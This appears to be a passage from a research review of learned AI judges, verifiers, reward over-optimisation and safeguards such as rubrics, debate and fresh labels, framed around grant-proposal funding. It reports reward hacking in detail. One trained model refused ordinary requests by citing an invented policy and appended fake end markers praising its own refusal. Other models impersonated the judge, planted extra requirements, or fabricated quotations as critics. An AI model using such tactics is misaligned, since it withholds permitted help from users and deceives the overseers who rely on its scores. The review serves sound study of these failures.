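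A funder can give the judge of a grant proposal earlier papers, the applicant's data and the rules of the call. These would help the judge notice that someone has already done the study or that the budget doesn't add up. The most useful document would be a report of the project's findings, but nobody can write that before the funding decision.

### When checking a fact is easier than stating it

Many arguments for learned judges rest on the assumption that checking is easier than producing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that this assumption covers three situations. A model may recognise a fact that it can't recall, check a solution that it couldn't have found, or prefer a piece of writing that it couldn't have written. The researchers studied facts because they can measure the answers objectively and trace them to particular training text.

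Researchers trained eight small models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. Every model learned to recognise the right answer before it could produce it. When they then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the original facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern when asked about real share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which people write about to very different extents. When there was very little text about a fact, the models could neither state nor check it. With somewhat more text they could check it but not state it, and with plenty they could do both. Checking a fact is therefore easier than stating it only when there is a moderate amount of text about it, and a judge may know too little about a neglected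 language to reach that range.

After training on a changed fact, models stated the new version but accepted both the old and new versions as correct. Similarly, a model trained on a field's latest standards might write proposals that meet them but still approve proposals that meet only the old ones. Nobody seems to have tested this.

How hard it is to check an answer also depends on how plausible the error is. Davidson and colleagues note that a model can more easily reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". A weak generator may make errors like "Banana", while a stronger one makes more errors like "London", which fits what Zhou and colleagues found.

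Choosing between research proposals is closest to the third situation, preferring something one couldn't have written. Davidson and colleagues say this kind of quality is hard to measure objectively, so their results on facts are weak evidence that models can judge proposals better than they can write them.

### Training verifiers and giving them more computing

The best evidence against a fixed limit comes from models trained specifically as verifiers. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 proofs marked by experts and about 1,200 that other models had repaired by following the experts' corrections. The reward depended on whether the verifier's reasons, as well as its verdict, matched the experts'. The final system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check.

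On 94 held-out proofs, this system accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of invalid ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5. It was thus better at grading these proofs despite being much weaker at mathematics. However, the sample is small, and the system may have seen other proofs of the same problems during training, so its lead could shrink on unfamiliar problems.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, improved verification by splitting it into two steps. Their system, OSVerify, first has a model read the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and list possible errors in each. In the second step, it checks each possible error separately, 16 times, to decide whether the error is real and whether it ruins the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if enough of the checks on any one error find it fatal. Deciding whether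 a particular error is real should be easier than searching a long argument for anything that might be wrong.

The researchers deliberately used weak models, so that the problems would be too hard for the verifier to solve reliably. They measured how many invalid proofs each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones, since valid solutions to hard problems are rare and losing one is costly. With gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, the results were:

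| Method | Putnam competition | Other competition problems | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 16 verdicts on the whole proof | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a trained second step | 90% | 83% | 62% |

If one proof in fifty is valid, experts who use the vote on research problems would read about 34 proofs for each valid one they find, compared with about 20 if they use the trained version of OSVerify.

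The improvement from training on the Putnam problems looks less reliable than the rest. The valid proofs there were official solutions and the invalid ones came from AI models, so training could have taught the verifier to recognise an official style. Training added only four points on the research problems and nothing on the other competition problems. The research set has only 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows just one false rejection. The researchers also chose each cut-off using the test proofs.

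More compute helped only up to a point. Extra votes on whole proofs soon stopped helping. For OSVerify, dividing a proof into quarters gave most of the available gain. When the researchers allowed no false rejections on the research problems, increasing the number of checks per suspected error from 10 to 30 raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 39% to 57%. That gain must end too, because more votes only give a more precise estimate of the model's existing judgement.

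The method has also worked on new research. Using frontier models, OSVerify found a mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions held after corrections. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), by a member of the OSVerify team, describes a draft proof about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify then found one using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra. The team chose which cases to report and the accounts don't give the number of false alarms, so these examples show that the method can find errors that stronger models miss, but not how often it does.

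### Whether this extends beyond proofs

Kong and colleagues could train their verifier because mathematicians broadly agree about what makes a proof invalid. Nie and colleagues used reference solutions to label most of their training errors. A funder that trained a verifier on its panel's criticisms would have neither advantage.

Proofs also suit the method because one fatal error is enough to reject them, whereas a research proposal can be good despite several real weaknesses. If OSVerify examined the small-language project, its first step would probably report that there is no established dataset and no agreed measure of success, and its second step would confirm both. The panel disagrees about whether these are reasons to reject the project, and asking 16 times wouldn't settle that. The English-language project has fewer weaknesses that anyone can confirm, so a system that searches harder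 for weaknesses could make a cautious panel even more cautious.

The method looks more promising for checking the reviews. Some of the disagreements in the TASTE study arose because a researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know of relevant earlier work. A model given the proposal and the literature could look for such mistakes in each reviewer's comments, and a second step could confirm them before the panel votes. This could stop the panel from rejecting the project because someone misread the budget, though the panel would still have to judge how much a neglected language matters.

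## Training a model to satisfy a learned judge

When a judge picks the best of fifty ideas, its mistakes affect only that choice, but when developers use its scores as a reward, the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. The judge's scores then keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, which is called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Suppose one in a thousand generated proposals has a quirk that makes the judge give it top marks regardless of merit. If a funder uses the judge to pick the best of 20 proposals, there is about a 2% chance that any of them has the quirk. But if the model is trained on the judge's marks, the quirk is rewarded each time it appears, so the model uses it more often, until nearly every proposal has it. The judge's error rates before training wouldn't reveal this problem, because the quirk was too rare to affect them.

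### How quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Buying enough judgements from people would have been too expensive, so they used a judge with 6 billion parameters in place of human opinion. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Then they trained a language model against each small judge and used the large one to measure how good the answers really were.

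Real quality rose and then fell as training went on. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was

quality = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here *d* measures how far the model's answers have moved from where they started (it is the square root of a standard statistic called the KL divergence). A larger α means that quality improves faster, and a larger β means that the judge's errors catch up sooner. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Quality is back where it started at *d* = e^(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times as far. With α = 1 and two made-up values of β, the curve gives:

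| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Quality gained at the peak | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 12.2 | 28.0 |

Larger judges had a smaller β and almost the same α, so a moderately better judge allowed much more useful training. A larger language model gained less from training but peaked at about the same distance from its starting point. Penalising the model for moving away from that point only had the same effect as stopping training early.

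Choosing the best of *N* answers shifts the output away from the original model's much less than reinforcement learning does. The KL divergence, which measures this shift, is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* for choosing, or 3.6 for 100 candidates and only 10 for 60,000. In reinforcement learning, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of that shift was harmless, and reinforcement learning peaked at a higher quality than choosing did, but training can take a model much further from the answers the judge was built to assess.

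Random errors in the judge can't explain the fall. If those errors followed a bell curve, quality would still rise with the score, as in the rule for best-of-*N* selection. Gao and colleagues think quality fell mainly because the model began to write answers unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, a judge trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length when extra length no longer helps.

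OpenAI also found that judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Collecting that many would take about 2,000 hours of expert time at TASTE's rate of about an hour per pair. The threshold may not apply to today's much stronger models, and it was inconsistent with some of OpenAI's other results at the time.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate judge, and fitted the same curve to it. More importantly, models can now actively deceive a judge. Gao and colleagues' models were too weak to do this, so they warned that their curves might break down for models that did.

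### Judges that reason

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and general requests that have no checkable answer. The stronger reference judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to match those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others had also been trained to copy the reference judge's reasoning, and wrote out their own before scoring. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training small language models.

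All the models trained with non-reasoning judges ended up hacking the reward. Most eventually received a perfect 9 from their own judge while their scores from the reference judge fell. Using a larger judge delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it.

Models trained by reasoning judges seemed to do much better, because the reference judge's scores also rose, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the outputs of one of these models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that it refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, and invented a policy that forbade them. It also added a false end-of-answer marker, followed by praise for the refusal. It used this strategy consistently in more than 100 examples. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against the strategy didn't help.

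The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That put it ahead of Gemini 2.5. (The other two models in the study didn't do as well on this benchmark.)

The judges' accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how training with them would go. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with the reference judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter one that did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect), yet the two produced very different results in training. Reasoning judges that hadn't copied the reference judge's reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking. One plausible explanation is that copying gave the small judges the reference judge's weaknesses, so outputs that fooled them also fooled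 the reference judge.

A funder therefore shouldn't treat a second AI judge's approval as proof that training worked. This is another reason to have people check the research ideas from Tong and colleagues' generator, since only AI models graded them.

### Rubrics and comparisons

Some remedies give a judge new information about quality. Others only make its existing scoring harder to exploit. These can delay the point at which further training starts to lower actual quality, but they can't correct the judge's errors about a project.

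A rubric is a list of weighted points that the judge marks separately. If experts write it, it adds information, because it lists what a doctor or lawyer would look for. It can also make a cheap judge good enough. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubrics for medical, legal and financial questions. Rewards from Gemma 4 26B, a free model, captured 95% of the available improvement on average. Grading 1,000 answers to the medical questions cost about 45 cents with Gemma, compared with $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference judges. However, the researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results, and training with one very weak judge left a small model well below its untrained score. The final marks also used rubrics, so the study couldn't measure anything the rubrics left out.

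In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a strong judge and medical rubrics, then had three frontier models compare its answers with the original model's. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

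The rubrics probably encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded including something and only 9% rewarded avoiding a fault. These rubrics were generated by software, but a set written by physicians had a similar imbalance (76% to 22.5%). Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing every way an answer could go wrong. A model trained on a funder's rubric might put a community partner and a pilot study in every proposal, whether or not they made sense.

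*Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a random selection of a rubric's points each time, which makes the rubric harder to exploit but adds no information about quality. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the reference judge wrote rubrics that slightly raised a non-reasoning judge's agreement, from 87.8 to 89.7, but the models trained with that judge still hacked the reward.

Asking which of two answers is better makes some judgements easier, but it doesn't seem to keep a judge from being deceived during training. Liu and colleagues found the same deception with pairwise judges, and training took about six times as long. The model learned to add requirements to the user's request that only its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own.

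Comparing two answers also doesn't show whether either is good. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues for well-calibrated judges, which could give an unfamiliar proposal a middling score instead of a confident wrong one. This limits the damage from the judges' lack of knowledge but doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

### Fresh labels and extra judges

New human labels do add information, especially if people label the answers the model is writing now. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If *k* judges in turn each cover an equal share of the distance, the final quality is

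*k* × (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*).

Using *k* fresh judges in turn therefore adds β*d* log *k* to the gain. In the made-up example with β = 0.4, the gain from one judge falls to zero at a distance of 12.2, but four judges in turn would give a gain of about 6.8 at the same distance. That is surely too optimistic, because it assumes that every new judge is as useful as the first, and fresh labels can't correct misconceptions that the labellers share.

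Retraining a judge only on recent answers can make it worse. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks where a good answer must meet two conditions. Suppose a funder wants proposals that are both feasible and important, and has a separate judge for feasibility. At first most bad proposals are infeasible, so the judge is good at spotting them. Once the model has learned to write feasible proposals, most bad ones are feasible but unimportant.

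Even a perfect feasibility judge then looks poor. If ties count as half, it ranks a good proposal above a bad one with probability 1 − *q*/2, where *q* is the share of bad proposals that are feasible. This probability falls from 92% when *q* is 0.16 to 52% when *q* is 0.96. A funder who saw it fall might retrain the judge on the latest proposals, which contain almost no infeasible examples. In tests on heart recordings, this kind of retraining made a model worse at its original task in every comparison. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented the damage.

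Another safeguard is to test each update on questions with known answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that a method called SPELL does this.

Extra judges add information only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on language questions that 100 people had each answered. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

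*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that combining several judges reduced reward hacking in training but didn't eliminate it, because the judges had similar weaknesses.

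### Critics and debate

In debate training, a generator writes an answer, a critic argues against it, and a judge decides. The critic can point out a flaw that the judge would have missed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One model played both generator and critic, and the judge was a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout training. If the judge gave the generator a reward of *r*, the critic got 1 − *r*.

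| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap to the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it declined with the judge alone. This stability may matter more than the extra two points of accuracy, because without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training.

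But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. Limits of up to 150 words worked. With a weaker judge, the critic produced made-up quotations and false claims that the generator had misread the question. Letting the generator reply partly made up for the weaker judge. A ready-made critic that didn't train alongside the generator was no better than having no critic.

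Debate adds information when the critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge can check it, so it suits mathematics. Debate would also help if a critic found that somebody had already built the dataset a proposal promised. But, like OSVerify, it couldn't settle how much the small-language project's known weaknesses should count. Kenton and colleagues say the most important open question is whether debate helps where nobody can check the answer.

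### Whether the judge sets a ceiling

A model can become better at a task than the judge that trains it. In the debate study, the judge solved about 67% of the new problems itself, and a model it trained even without a critic solved 72.6%. People sometimes argue that the limit is instead how well the judge can tell good answers from bad.

There is also a theoretical case against the stronger claim. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a judge that makes random errors. Let *p* be the share of wrong answers, and *J* the judge's true positive rate minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then *p* changes at the rate

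−η(*J*/σ)*p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is above zero, *p* keeps falling towards zero, however weak the judge. If *J* is below zero, wrong answers take over.

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time. Filtering out the rejected answers once raises accuracy only to 54.5%. Training repeatedly on the judge's verdicts improves the model about a tenth as fast as training with a perfect judge. But each round starts from a slightly better model, so in theory the gains continue until nearly every answer is right. As in other reinforcement learning, the model must already produce some right answers.

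The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the judge's errors are random. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of ordinary wrong answers, and 99% of wrong answers that contain an invented policy. If answers with invented policies are rare at first, *J* is close to 0.6 and the judge looks excellent. But those answers earn the most reward, so by the same logic they eventually replace all other answers.

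Faulty software tests seem to be closer to the random case. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with real test suites that missed some bugs. Wrong programs didn't become more common overall, but the undeserved rewards were concentrated on certain predictable tasks. An average across tasks would hide that concentration.

Learned judges do much worse. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics with judges that never changed. The smaller model began with 33% of its answers right, and four of its judges gave these results:

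| Judge | Chance of scoring a right answer above a wrong one | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 75.9% | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74.0% | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.4% | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.5% | 47% → 58% | 33% |

All four judges started much better than chance, but none produced a lasting improvement. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were generally fooled less. The larger model gained 5.4 points with an answer key but never more than 4 with a judge. The models are very small, and the smaller made no clear progress even with the answer key, so the experiment is better evidence of the harm a weak judge can do than of an exact ceiling.

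A model can also generalise, well or badly, beyond the cases its judge rewarded. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model memorised it for that question. Neither the judge's mistakes nor its correct verdicts spread much to other questions. Even an answer key added only about one correct answer per hundred new questions, beyond those that training would have produced anyway. Rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own earlier answers, with no judge or labels, worked almost as well as the answer key. Most of the models' ability on new questions therefore came from what they already knew, and the judge's knowledge didn't limit it.

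Models did learn a judge's bias against a whole category of answers. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Of the new questions of this kind that the model could answer before training with this judge, it then refused 98%, although it still answered nearly all those about present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital 94% of the time. Using a vote of five judges did nearly as much harm, because those judges also tended to reject correct answers about former states.

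A funder could create the same problem if its judge marked down a dozen good proposals on neglected languages. The model might learn to avoid the whole subject, even if the judge would have accepted some later proposals on it.

The ceiling also rises if the judge improves during training, as it did when Reddy M and Karmakar kept correcting their judge with real results. A long training run with a fixed judge is therefore the worst combination.

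### Signs that training has gone too far

The judge's own scores rarely reveal over-optimisation, but other signs do:

- Marks from people or a stronger judge level off while the training judge's scores keep climbing. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at rubric points a model had just begun to earn. With a weak judge, the share that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%.
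- The judge accepts nearly everything, or its scores jump after a long period of slow progress. A jump can be genuine, so someone should read the answers.
- Answers contain text aimed at the judge, such as praise for themselves. When Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, the model was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through. The judge's explanations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500.
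- Answers grow longer and cover more points, but readers who haven't seen the rubric like them less.
- The model begins to refuse or avoid one kind of case. Overall accuracy can hide this, so developers need to check each category separately.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a test that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two likelihoods move closer together. With a weak judge, the likelihoods stopped converging around the time real quality peaked, while the judge's scores were still rising. A developer can use this test to detect when the model has stopped learning the rubric, but not to check whether the rubric describes good work.

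A funder would still need some expert opinions that are never used in the reward. It could ask a few outside researchers to read a random sample of the model's choices every few hundred training steps, without showing them the judge's scores. It should add some proposals on neglected subjects, because the random sample might contain none.
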